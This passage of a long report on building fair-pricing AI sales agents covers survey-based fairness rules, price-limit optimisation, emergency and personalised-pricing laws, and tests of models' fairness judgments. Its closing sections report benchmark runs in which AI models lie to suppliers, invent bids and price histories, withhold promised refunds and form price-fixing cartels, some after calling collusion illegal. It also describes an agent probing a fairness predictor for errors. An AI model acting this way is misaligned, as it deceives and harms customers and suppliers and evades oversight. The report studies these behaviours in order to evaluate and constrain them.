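The survey also doesn't settle whether the firm is entitled to its usual profit per shovel or its usual total profit. The lettuce vignette, as Eyster and colleagues quote it, specified that the grocer had bought "the usual quantity", so he would have earned less than usual if he had absorbed the cost. The hardware store would earn $400 by charging everyone $15, compared with $350 in a normal week, because it sells 30 more shovels. If the store is entitled only to its usual total profit, the extra sales already make up for the higher cost.

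The reason the wholesale cost went up may also matter. Respondents let the grocer pass on an increase that followed a transport mix-up. A wholesaler that charged $2 more only because of the forecast would be doing what most people condemn in a shop. Nobody asked respondents whether the store could fairly pass that increase on to its customers.

At $15, there are also too few shovels for everyone who wants one. Earlier evidence favours a queue and a limit of one per customer, but it doesn't show whether regular customers should come first.

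A survey would cost far more than the $100 difference between the first and third readings here, but a trade association or the agent's developer could pay for one on behalf of thousands of shops. In the meantime, the agent can hold the price at $15, which complies with every reading, and ask the manager whether to charge $16.

### Written principles used in training

A developer could put the rule in words and train a model to follow it. The rule might read, "Do not charge more because customers need the product more. You may add any increase in what this item cost you." This approach is attractive mainly because a model that has learned the idea behind these sentences might apply it to return periods, haggling or delivery slots, which no price formula covers.

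The text has to be precise enough for two people to apply it the same way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes this point about honesty, calling it a good value but an incomplete decision procedure. OpenAI therefore adds examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, usually to hard requests near the boundary. In the shovel case, an example about selling old stock at $16 would teach a model more than one about charging $50 in a blizzard.

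An agent may fail to follow even a clear principle. OpenAI says its models depart from the Model Spec because training can lag behind the text, teach something that conflicts with it, miss unusual situations, or produce right answers for the wrong reasons, so that the model fails when circumstances change. *SpecEval* (2025) describes one such failure, in which an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering even though the Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rewarding a sales agent for customer ratings could undermine a written fairness principle in the same way.

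### A model that predicts public verdicts

Developers could instead train a second model on the survey answers. It would read a description of each planned action and estimate *u*, the share of the public that would call the action unfair. The model would need no explicit rule, so it could learn patterns that dual entitlement misses, such as the public's approval of firms that share their savings.

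Shimizu and colleagues offer some evidence that this kind of learning works. They trained a simple model on one person's answers at a time about when an agent may buy without asking, then tested it on cases it had not seen. With 30 to 40 answers per person, the models had a median score of 0.79, ranging from 0.61 to 0.93, and did better than any combination of instructions and language model they tried. But what the models learned did not carry over between clothes and hotel bookings. The study also predicted individuals' answers, whereas a pricing agent needs the distribution of opinion in a population, which takes far more respondents.

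The greater danger is that the agent will search for the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 2% of unfair actions, and the agent submits 100 different ones. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that the predictor will approve at least one, and a profit-maximising agent will choose it. Developers can limit the number of attempts and have a person review the most profitable approved actions. Safer still, they can restrict the predictor to adding restrictions or flagging questionable actions, so that its approval can never override a fixed rule.

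### A limit or penalty inside the price optimiser

Many firms already set prices with software that searches for the most profitable ones, and a developer can put the rule directly into that search. For each batch of shovels *i*, let *pᵢ* be the price, *cᵢ* the cost and *qᵢ* the number sold. The problem is to choose prices that

maximise Σ (*pᵢ* − *cᵢ*)*qᵢ*

subject to *pᵢ* ≤ *p*₀ + max(0, *cᵢ* − *c*₀),

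with sales no greater than stock or demand. In the example, the software would charge $15 and $17 and sell everything. It would try higher prices if it could, but no amount of profit can buy an exemption.

This form fails when its costs or reference prices are wrong, and it doesn't cover return periods, sales pitches or selective discounts. Within its scope, though, it is the most dependable of the four because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. A fairness rule also doesn't have to slow the software down. Jaillet and colleagues added theirs to five standard sales algorithms without changing the order of computing time.

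A penalty is more flexible. The software could subtract λ dollars from its score for each dollar by which the price exceeds the limit. But if 100 shovels are certain to sell, each dollar added to the price earns another $100, so a λ of $90 would have no effect and a λ of $110 would work as a ban. If 200 shovels were certain to sell, a λ of $110 would have no effect either. A developer who wants a penalty should therefore apply it to each unit sold and make it grow faster than the excess.

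Eyster and colleagues' model of perceived markups contains no forbidden prices, only customers who buy less when a markup looks too high. Those customers estimate the seller's cost from their earlier belief and the price *P*:

estimated cost = *B*^γ × [*P*(ε − 1)/ε]^(1 − γ).

Here *B* is what they previously believed the cost to be, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how firmly they hold to that belief. As before, ε measures how sensitive sales would be to price if nobody cared about fairness. The perceived markup *M* is the price divided by the estimated cost, and sales are proportional to

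*P*^(−ε) × *F*^(ε − 1), where *F* = 1 − θ[*M* − ε/(ε − 1)].

The number θ measures how strongly customers resent a high markup. When the markup looks normal, *F* equals 1, and it falls as the markup appears to rise.

Suppose ε is 2, γ is ½ and θ is 1 (all invented), and customers are used to paying $15. A store whose shovels cost it $10 each then makes the most profit by charging $15, whereas it would charge $20 if customers didn't care about fairness. The table shows what happens when conditions change, with ample stock in every row but the last.

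| Situation | Highest price under the fixed limit | Most profitable price in the perceived-markup model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost is $10, usual demand | $15 | $15.00 |
| Cost rises to $12 | $17 | $17.31 |
| Cost falls to $8 | $15 | $12.50 |
| Cost is $12, demand triples, only 100 in stock | $17 | $18.89 |

In the last row, resentment limits the price, but the store still charges $1.89 more than its costs justify because of the shortage. If it could buy as many shovels as it liked at $12, the price would stay at $17.31 even with tripled demand, because customers would be just as sensitive to price as before.

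The model would make a poor norm for other reasons too. An agent that optimised against it would gain by making customers overestimate the store's costs, and a store that kept charging $18.89 would stop losing goodwill once customers got used to the price. The fixed limit is based on the true cost and an earlier permitted price, so neither tactic would work.

The model is more useful as a forecast, especially when costs fall. The limit allows the store to keep the whole saving, but according to the model, the store would earn more by cutting the price to $12.50. An agent could use the limit to decide which prices are permitted and the model to choose among them. In practice, the limit may seldom constrain a firm whose costs have risen. Eyster and colleagues collect four studies of manufacturers, in which prices rose by about 0.4% on average for each 1% increase in cost. At that rate, a cost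 increase from $10 to $12 would raise the price from $15 to $16.20, well below the $17 limit.

### A test set used before deployment

Survey cases can also serve as a test that the agent must pass before it sets real prices. Each case gives the agent a stock list, a cost history and a forecast, and the tester compares the agent's price with the permitted range. A firm can test an agent from any supplier this way, even if it can't see how the supplier trained the agent. OpenAI has published a test set of this kind, Model Spec Evals, designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a small number of representative scenarios.

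The tests need to catch excessive caution as well as unfairness. An agent that never raised a price would pass every test about storms, but it would lose money whenever costs went up. When opinion is split, the correct answer should be to ask a person. Testers should also keep the cases out of the agent's training and add new ones based on its mistakes in real shops. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a similar plan to expand the company's tests with cases from real use.

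An agent that makes no mistakes on a test set of 300 randomly chosen cases could still break the rule in up to 1% of decisions, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the fashion platform that made 17,000 pricing decisions a day, that would mean up to 170 violations daily. A test set can therefore show that an agent isn't ready, but it can't replace a price limit applied to every sale. A shop would do best to put the price limit in the optimiser, use written principles for conduct the limit doesn't cover, and test the whole system.

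### How AI developers have used public opinion

AI companies have already consulted the public about how chatbots should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The two organisations then trained a small experimental model on the principles with the widest support. Anthropic later added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the principles it used for its Claude 3 models.

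OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that resembles the pricing surveys more closely. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, judged concrete cases. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

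An average of 80% could mean that four in five people agreed on every case, or that everyone agreed on 60% of cases and split evenly on the rest, so it doesn't show whether there was a near-consensus. The reasoning model was also an imperfect stand-in for the Model Spec, since its earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the text.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. For pricing, this suggests using software to find the cases where a rule fails and having people work out why.

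OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure it interpreted their views correctly. A pricing survey could avoid this problem cheaply. After deriving a rule, developers would describe what it permits, including awkward cases such as charging $16 for old stock, and ask a new sample of people whether that matches what they consider fair.

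### What the Model Spec requires towards customers

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a store that builds an agent on OpenAI's model is the "developer", a customer who chats with the agent is a "user", and a supplier the agent negotiates with is a third party. The model must follow the store's instructions unless they conflict with OpenAI's higher-ranking rules, including those on serious harm and obeying the law. The customer's instructions rank below the store's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a car dealer's bot should refuse when a customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1.

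By default, the model may not mislead customers or third parties, whether by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. This rule would help against a "was" price that had lasted only three weeks. The store can cancel the rule only by explicit instruction, and telling the model to maximise profit isn't enough. In another example, a firm tells its bot to conceal which model it runs on, and OpenAI counts a false "I'm not sure" as the correct reply. OpenAI adds that using a model to mislead people may break its separate usage policies, so the firm could lose its account, but the model is still supposed to comply.

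These provisions come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document that December to add principles for users under 18 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

None of these rules limits what a store may charge. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects firms that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. A store that wants a fairness limit can include one in its instructions, and customers can't override it. If a store leaves the limit out, the model may not add one itself, since OpenAI forbids its models to adopt further goals or enforce morality. A limit that binds every store using the model would have to come from the law or from OpenAI, at a level that developers can't override.

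## Pricing laws as a test of writing judgments into rules

Legislators have already written price limits that bind every seller, at least in emergencies. Their statutes have to settle questions that a survey about fair prices can leave open, such as which day's price counts as the earlier price and who has to prove what a shovel cost. Otherwise shopkeepers couldn't obey the law and prosecutors couldn't show that somebody had broken it. Developers who want software to follow public judgments have much the same job.

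### California's emergency price law

California enacted section 396 of its Penal Code to stop sellers from taking unfair advantage of consumers in an emergency, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *Price Gouging*. The California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging* explains that the law takes effect as soon as the President, the governor or the executive officer of a city or county declares an emergency. Sellers then may not raise the price of many consumer goods and services by more than 10%.

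A seller that exceeds the 10% limit has a defence if it can prove that its supplier charged it more. Even then, as the law firm Proskauer explains, the price may be no more than 10% above the total of the seller's cost and the markup it customarily applied just before the emergency.

These elements correspond closely to dual entitlement. The price before the emergency is the reference price p₀, and the supplier's increase is a cost shock that takes the unit cost from c₀ to c₁. If the seller reckons its markup in dollars, the customary markup is the reference profit, p₀ − c₀. Cost plus markup is then p₀ + (c₁ − c₀), and the highest legal price is

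1.1 × [p₀ + max(0, c₁ − c₀)].

This is the dual-entitlement limit plus 10 percent. The table applies both limits to the hardware store's $20 shovels, assuming the store is in the Californian mountains and the county has declared an emergency.

| Situation | Dual-entitlement limit | California's limit |
|---|---|---|
| A shovel still costs the store $12 | $20 | $22 |
| The supplier now charges $15 | $23 | $25.30 |
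| The supplier now charges $9 | $20 | $22 |
| A seller new to shovels pays $12 for one | no earlier price | $18 |

The surveys don't support the 10% allowance. Most respondents objected even to the grocery chain's 5% premium in the town where it had no competitor. The allowance makes more sense as a convenience, since it lets shops round their prices and make small errors without committing a crime. An agent that treated it as permission would raise the price of every shovel to $22 as soon as the county declared an emergency. That increase would be legal, but it would be based purely on demand, and most people in the original surveys condemned such increases.

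The last row of the table is instead a cost-plus rule. A seller that starts offering a product after the declaration may charge at most 50% more than it paid. Legislators needed this rule because such a seller has no reference price. It can produce odd results, such as limiting the newcomer to $18 for a shovel that the established store can sell for $22. Developers will need some rule of this kind for an agent that adds new products during a shortage, but the 1986 vignettes offer little help with it.

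### What legislators had to add

The choice of benchmark date can change how much a store may charge. Suppose the store's agent sees the forecast and raises the price to $32 on Wednesday, and the county declares an emergency on Thursday. If the law used Wednesday's price as the benchmark, the store could then charge $35.20. Caseria, in *Amended California Price Gouging Law Closes Potential Loopholes*, describes changes that let a declaration set an earlier benchmark date and that also address gaps concerning online sales and new products.

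Software that reprices constantly makes the benchmark harder to determine. If a shovel's price moved between $18 and $24 during the previous week, the legal limit could be anywhere from $19.80 to $26.40, depending on the hour of the declaration. Proskauer suggests that sellers with complicated pricing may have to calculate an average. An agent's designer should choose the method before a declaration, because afterward the store has a reason to prefer the highest figure.

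The limits also need an end date. Limits on most goods last 30 days unless officials extend them, while limits on repair and cleanup work last 180 days. After storms in late December 2025, the 180-day limits ran until 22 June 2026 in six counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, according to *Price Gouging*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES. Because the office publishes the places and dates, an agent can check whether a limit applies without deciding for itself what counts as an emergency.

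The same page lists what the statute covers, including food, other consumer goods, emergency supplies, hotel rooms and rented homes. Legislators had to decide what to cover, although respondents to the pandemic surveys did not clearly distinguish necessities from luxuries.

The cost defence puts the burden of proof on the seller, so an agent needs a supplier's invoice to justify an increase above 10%, and a missing invoice should count against the increase. The defence is also narrower than dual entitlement. It covers what the supplier of the goods charges, so a store that paid its own courier $3 a shovel should ask a lawyer before charging $23.

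Breaking the law can lead to a year in jail, a fine of up to $10,000, civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and compulsory refunds, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney. If each sale counted as a violation, selling 40 shovels at $32 could cost the store $100,000 in civil penalties, for $400 of revenue above the legal limit. An agent that only weighed the penalty against the gain might still break the law if it thought the chance of prosecution was below 0.4%. Developers should therefore make the legal limit a fixed constraint instead of treating the penalty as a cost.

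### New York's vaguer standard

Section 396-r of New York's General Business Law forbids "unconscionably excessive" prices for essential goods when something abnormally disrupts the market. It sets no percentage limit, so a judge decides whether the excess is extreme or the seller used unfair leverage. A gross disparity between the seller's current and earlier prices is enough to make an initial case. The seller can answer that it only preserved its earlier profit margin, or that it had to pay costs outside its control. Dual entitlement would allow nearly the same defenses.

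The vaguer law covers more in two ways. It applies when bad weather only threatens disruption, so a forecast might be enough without the declaration that California requires. It also refers to unfair leverage, which lets it address conduct that no price ceiling can, such as when the landlord exploited his tenant's new job to raise the rent, which 91% of respondents called unfair.

But nobody can calculate an unconscionable price. A judge would probably condemn a $60 shovel and ignore one at $20.50, while lawyers could argue over one at $25. The statute works because a court settles such arguments after the sale, whereas an agent has to set the price beforehand. If developers copy the vague wording into its instructions, the agent has to guess where the limit is. It would do better to follow a fixed limit and refer a sale to a person when it has evidence that the customer has nowhere else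 to go. The vague standard would then be used to decide when a person should review a price, which requires less precision than setting the price.

### Personalised pricing and an opinion still forming

Emergency price laws address a practice that people have resented for generations, but regulators are writing rules on personalised pricing before they know how common it is. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) acknowledges that the extent of the practice "is not well understood" and that its effects on consumers are unclear. The Commission (FTC) is the main federal consumer protection agency.

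Most people seem to dislike the practice, but how many object depends on how the question is worded. Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork Celebrates Passage of New York’s One Fair Price Act*, a campaign group's press release, refers to majorities of Americans who support efforts to end "these deceptive pricing practices". Few people would defend a practice that an interviewer had just called deceptive, so a developer would also need to see a majority under neutral wording. The 2016 Dutch survey offers some reassurance, since a clear majority objected even when the question described a discount.

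People also seem to care how precisely a firm singles them out. A 2020 study by Priester and colleagues, which the FTC quotes, found that people consider it less fair to use personal information to set prices for individuals than to set prices for broader groups of customers. This suggests that a student discount would offend fewer people than a discount that software calculated for one student.

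These opinions may not be settled, because many people know little about the practice. The FTC cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their personal data. A survey meant to guide an agent should therefore explain which data the firm used and whether the price went up or down before asking people to judge the practice.

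### Instacart and Walmart

Consumer Reports, Groundwork and the media organisation More Perfect Union found that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, had enrolled shoppers in AI-enabled price experiments without their knowledge. Some shoppers could pay up to 23% more than others. In January 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, demanded the company's records, according to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document “Price Experiments”* (2026). James was concerned that Instacart's notices to customers might not comply with the state's new law on the use of personal data in pricing.

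However, a price experiment can assign each shopper a price at random, without using personal data, so a law about personal data may not apply. Random assignment leaves the shopper who pays 23% more no better off. Her higher price also doesn't reflect the seller's costs, so dual entitlement doesn't justify it if her reference is what other shoppers pay. An agent can avoid this problem and still learn how customers respond to prices by changing the price for everyone from one week to the next.

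Walmart says it prices "the product, not the person". This principle is easier to test than most fairness rules. Developers could change the customer's name, address and purchase history, keep the product, store and time the same, and check that the agent's price doesn't change. But an agent could pass this test while charging everybody $32 for a shovel in a storm, or charging more in every town where the store has no competitor. An agent needs both Walmart's principle and the dual-entitlement formula, because they forbid different things.

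Outsiders can't easily check whether a retailer keeps such a promise. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that in October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Walmart, Target, Uber, DoorDash and major airlines, to answer questions about their use of personal data in pricing. The order doesn't imply that Walmart broke its promise.

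### Disclosure and prohibition

New York already requires sellers that use personal data to set prices by algorithm to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", as Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* explains. The statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025), requires the notice to appear at or near the price, at the same time and in the same medium. It exempts insurers, banks, and ride-hailing fares that use location only to work out distance and time. An agent could comply with a line of code, but customers can't tell from the notice whether they are paying more or less than others, or which data made the difference.

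In June 2026 the state legislature voted to replace disclosure with a ban, the One Fair Price Act. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports that the act would bar businesses from setting individual prices based on data such as browsing history, location, income or inferred household size. Dynamic pricing algorithms would stay legal if they didn't use personal data to set prices, but they would be subject to a modified disclosure requirement. A store could still let an algorithm raise prices for everyone during a storm, though it might have to display a notice. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill, and had not signed it by mid-November. If she signs it, it takes effect 180 days later, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

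Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle already have bans, Smalley reports. New York City's council passed one by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. New Jersey also stopped shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). New York's legislators did not restrict such labels, according to Campbell's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). A shelf label shows the same price to everyone in front of it, so New Jersey's freeze does more to slow dynamic pricing than to prevent personalised pricing.

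Congress hasn't given the FTC the power to ban personalised pricing outright. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices, but "unfair" has a narrower meaning in law than in the surveys. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's proposed statement of 19 August 2026, a firm that personalises prices where customers reasonably expect uniform ones should disclose that it does so, on what basis, and with what types of data. New York's notice tells customers only that the firm personalises prices. The FTC took comments until 25 September and had not finalised the statement by early December.

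The proposal gives seven examples of conduct that would raise concerns if it weren't adequately disclosed. In one, a hotel charges more because its data suggest that a guest is travelling to a funeral. In others, a ride-hailing company charges more because a customer has no rival's app installed or seems to be having a medical emergency, and a shop charges a recent victim of crime more for a security camera. In all seven, the seller uses data to find somebody who needs the product badly or can't easily go elsewhere, much as the landlord did, and none involves a customer who is simply rich.

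Disclosure seems a strange remedy for such cases. If a hotel openly told a guest that her price was higher because she was going to a funeral, most people would probably think worse of the hotel. The FTC takes no position on whether such a price would be unfair once disclosed. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues that the agency should also limit how businesses may use the data. An agent's designer can do this without waiting for the FTC by keeping evidence of need or dependence out of the pricing system.

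The FTC's test has another weakness if firms can change what people expect. The agency accepts that customers in some markets, such as insurance, already expect individual prices. If enough grocers personalised their prices for long enough, their customers might come to expect it too, and the duty to disclose could lapse. A specification avoids this drift if its reference point is fixed to practices the rule has already allowed.

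### The case against the bans

The best argument against a ban is that some poorer customers would pay more or go without. Suppose a store buys shovels for $12 each. Fifty of its customers would pay up to $28 for one, and another fifty, who are poorer, would pay up to $16. If the store must charge everyone the same price, it earns most by charging $28, which makes an $800 profit but leaves the poorer customers without shovels. If it can charge the poorer customers $16, it earns another $200, they get their shovels, and nobody pays more than before.

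The result depends on the numbers, though. If the richer customers would pay only $19, the best single price is $16, and everyone buys a shovel. Personalised pricing would then charge the richer customers $3 more and the poorer ones the same. The research that the FTC reviews suggests that personalised pricing raises profits and helps some consumers at the expense of others. It also suggests that consumers become less likely to gain as the methods grow more sophisticated. Competition limits the harm to consumers, but one study found that they can be worse off when only some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can.

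Legislators have tried to preserve the useful discounts. New York City's bill exempts loyalty schemes and transparent discounts for groups such as veterans and students. The state bill also has exceptions, but according to Loeb & Loeb, it requires discounts to be uniformly available and firms to tell customers when they apply one automatically. Under such rules, a store could probably offer the $16 shovel openly to anyone on a low income. The dual-entitlement formula would let the store quietly withhold that price only from customers who have no other shop nearby, but these rules would not. Poorer customers would miss the discount under these rules if they belong to no recognised group or never learn that they qualify.

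Businesses also complain that the definitions are too broad. The Business Council of New York State warned in *S.3008/A.3008, Part X*, a memo on the proposals behind New York's disclosure law, that purchases of ordinary groceries could count as sensitive data. Prenatal vitamins suggest pregnancy, infant formula suggests age, and an egg substitute might suggest an allergy serious enough to be a disability. A rule against using such data could stop a shop from sending formula coupons to people who buy formula. This is a reasonable objection to the drafting, and a developer who tells an agent to ignore "personal data" without defining the term will face the same problem.

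### What an agent's designer can take from the statutes

An agent has to obey these laws whatever the surveys show, but the survey results can be used to restrict it further. The simplest arrangement is to calculate the legal limit and the fairness limit separately and apply the lower one. For the store's existing shovels in a Californian emergency, the fairness limit of $20 applies because it is lower than the legal limit of $22. For a seller new to shovels, the only limit is the statutory $18. Where a state bans personalised prices, the agent has to charge everyone the same price, even if each individual price would satisfy the formula.

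Where the statutes don't strictly apply, developers can still borrow details from them, such as a benchmark date set before the shortage and a burden of proof on the seller. Borrowing the 10% ceiling for ordinary shortages would be less wise. If it applied whenever demand rose, it would allow price increases that the public considers unfair, and it could also discourage sellers from bringing in more stock.

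Most of an agent's decisions fall outside these laws. A statute that depends on an emergency declaration doesn't cover an ordinary snowfall or a shortage of dolls before Christmas. New York's disclosure law defines a consumer as a natural person, so it doesn't protect a small café whose supplier's agent has worked out how much the café can afford. Haggling is even harder to cover. A customer who tells a sales agent that she must dig out her car by morning has supplied personal data about what she would pay. Human sellers have always listened for such remarks, and buyers who haggle don't expect everyone to pay the same price. The FTC's test might therefore let the agent use the remark without disclosure, although the agent would be exploiting her need just as the landlord exploited his tenant's.

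## What current models judge fair and how they behave

Current language models are trained on a great deal of text about fairness, so one might price goods fairly without a written specification from the firm. It would have to judge fairness as people do, and act on those judgments after the firm has told it to make money. Researchers have tested models' judgments with survey questions and their conduct in simulated businesses.

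### The snow shovel question

The economist John Horton began putting classic survey questions to GPT-3 in 2023. In the current version of that study, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) gave GPT-4 the snow shovel case. They told the model to answer as someone with one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and raised the shovel's price from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100, collecting 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations of outlook and price.

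GPT-4 always called the original rise to $20 unfair or very unfair when it answered as a socialist or leftist. It was much more tolerant when it answered as a conservative or libertarian, though a few of the conservative answers condemned a price of $100. Larger increases generally got worse ratings. Horton and colleagues suggest that the original Canadian respondents may have leaned left, since they came from two big cities, but the 1986 paper doesn't report their politics.

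In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical. Real groups are rarely unanimous, and an agent that follows public opinion needs data on what share of people object. Averaging over the six outlooks wouldn't provide that figure. If the left-wing answers all condemn a price and the right-wing answers all accept it, the average reflects only how many answers of each kind the researchers requested.

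GPT-4 had also very probably been trained on text about the 1986 surveys. To check whether it was reciting them, Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten similar cases, such as a bakery that charges more for bread before a holiday and a shop that charges more for sunscreen before a heatwave. They report that the pattern held. These examples mention higher demand but not higher costs, so they don't show whether the model would judge a price increase fair when the seller's costs had gone up, which is the distinction that dual entitlement depends on. A developer could test this easily by adding the lettuce and peanut butter cases, with the goods and amounts changed so that the model is less likely to recognise them.

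### Verdicts on dividing goods

Two larger studies compare models with people directly, but they test how each divides things rather than how each judges prices. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the questions that 150 people had already answered, ten per person. In one question, four pirates share ten items of treasure. The respondent gets a trophy and a jacket, worth $73 to them out of a total of $236, and has to say whether this share is acceptable.

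The models' answers matched people's between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4, a small model) of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the seven, matched 61%. Random guessing would match about half, since nearly all the questions have two possible answers. But people disagree with one another, so no model could match every answer. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always accepts it matches only 75% of them. A fairer measure is how often a model's usual answer was also the most common human answer, which ranged from 60% to 82%. This measure is still rough because each question had only about four human answers.

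The models were stricter than people. They were more likely to approve a division in which no pirate would prefer another's share, but their approval fell sharply when a division met only a weaker standard. Han and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on the human answers, but this mostly taught them to give the most common answer to each question. That would be a serious fault in a model meant to predict public judgments of prices, because the model would predict full approval where only a narrow majority approved, such as the 53% who sided with the table factory.

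*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also found that models were stricter than people. It compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four models, with 1,159 adults. One player divided 30 points with another, and an observer could wipe out the first player's earnings by giving up some of their own ten points. People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as they had to give up more points. The models punished much more often once the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, but hardly more often as it became more unequal after that. The estimated odds imply that in a case people punished half the time, o3-mini would have punished about 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 98%. All four models are now old. The two that reason at length were more responsive than the other two to how many points they had to give up.

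An agent that insisted only on splitting the gain from each sale evenly could still raise prices in ways the public considers unfair. Before a storm, it could charge $26 for a shovel to someone willing to pay $40. Most of the surveyed public would condemn that $6 increase.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests what models do when they run a business. A model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and deals with complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. The instruction, as Radio Royal quotes it, begins "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

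Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, made $8,017, a record at the time. According to Inc., the model offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". It later refused many other refunds. Claude World reports that the model's review of the year listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies. Although it was ordering from competitors, it also told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

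Later models have not improved steadily. The table draws on three 2026 publications by Andon Labs: *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. Its information on deception by Opus 5 comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Price-fixing | Deception and refunds |
|---|---|---|
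| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier models | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Started every cartel in its five Arena games | Lied to a supplier about a rival's quote |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games | Invented supplier bids, ignored refund complaints |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Rejected collusion about thirty times | Invented price histories, refused refunds |
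| GPT-6 Sol (September) | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it paid one supplier $1.35 for a soda and told another that it was paying $1.00, a price the first supplier had refused. The second supplier matched the false price. Another time, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices.

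A model can score well without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra made the most money of any model in the September comparison, an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5 ($9,235 against $11,182), but a refusal to collude doesn't explain the difference, because these were solo runs with no rivals to collude with.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in the July competition, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street. The models broke some of these agreements, which may have benefited customers. In an exchange that Reece (2026) quotes from TechCrunch, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed.

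If the three machines together sell 100 drinks a day and every customer picks the cheapest (both simplifications), each seller makes a profit of about $22 a day at the agreed price of $2.15. A seller that cuts its price by one cent while the others keep to the agreement makes $64. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived its rivals by doing this, but it also saved its customers a cent per drink, and keeping its promise would have meant continuing an illegal cartel.

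### Models that recognise misconduct and go ahead

Fable 5 is the clearest case of a model acting against its own judgment. In one run it wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run it considered offering a rival a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A tester who had only asked Fable 5 whether price-fixing was acceptable would have learned little about how it would behave, even though its answer would have been correct.

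In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Even allowing for that, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 wrote emails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

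A model that behaves well only because it expects a penalty may stop doing so in a shop where nobody checks. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid penalties. It once wrote that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". On another occasion it noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that price coordination didn't break the rules, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. By contrast, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion.

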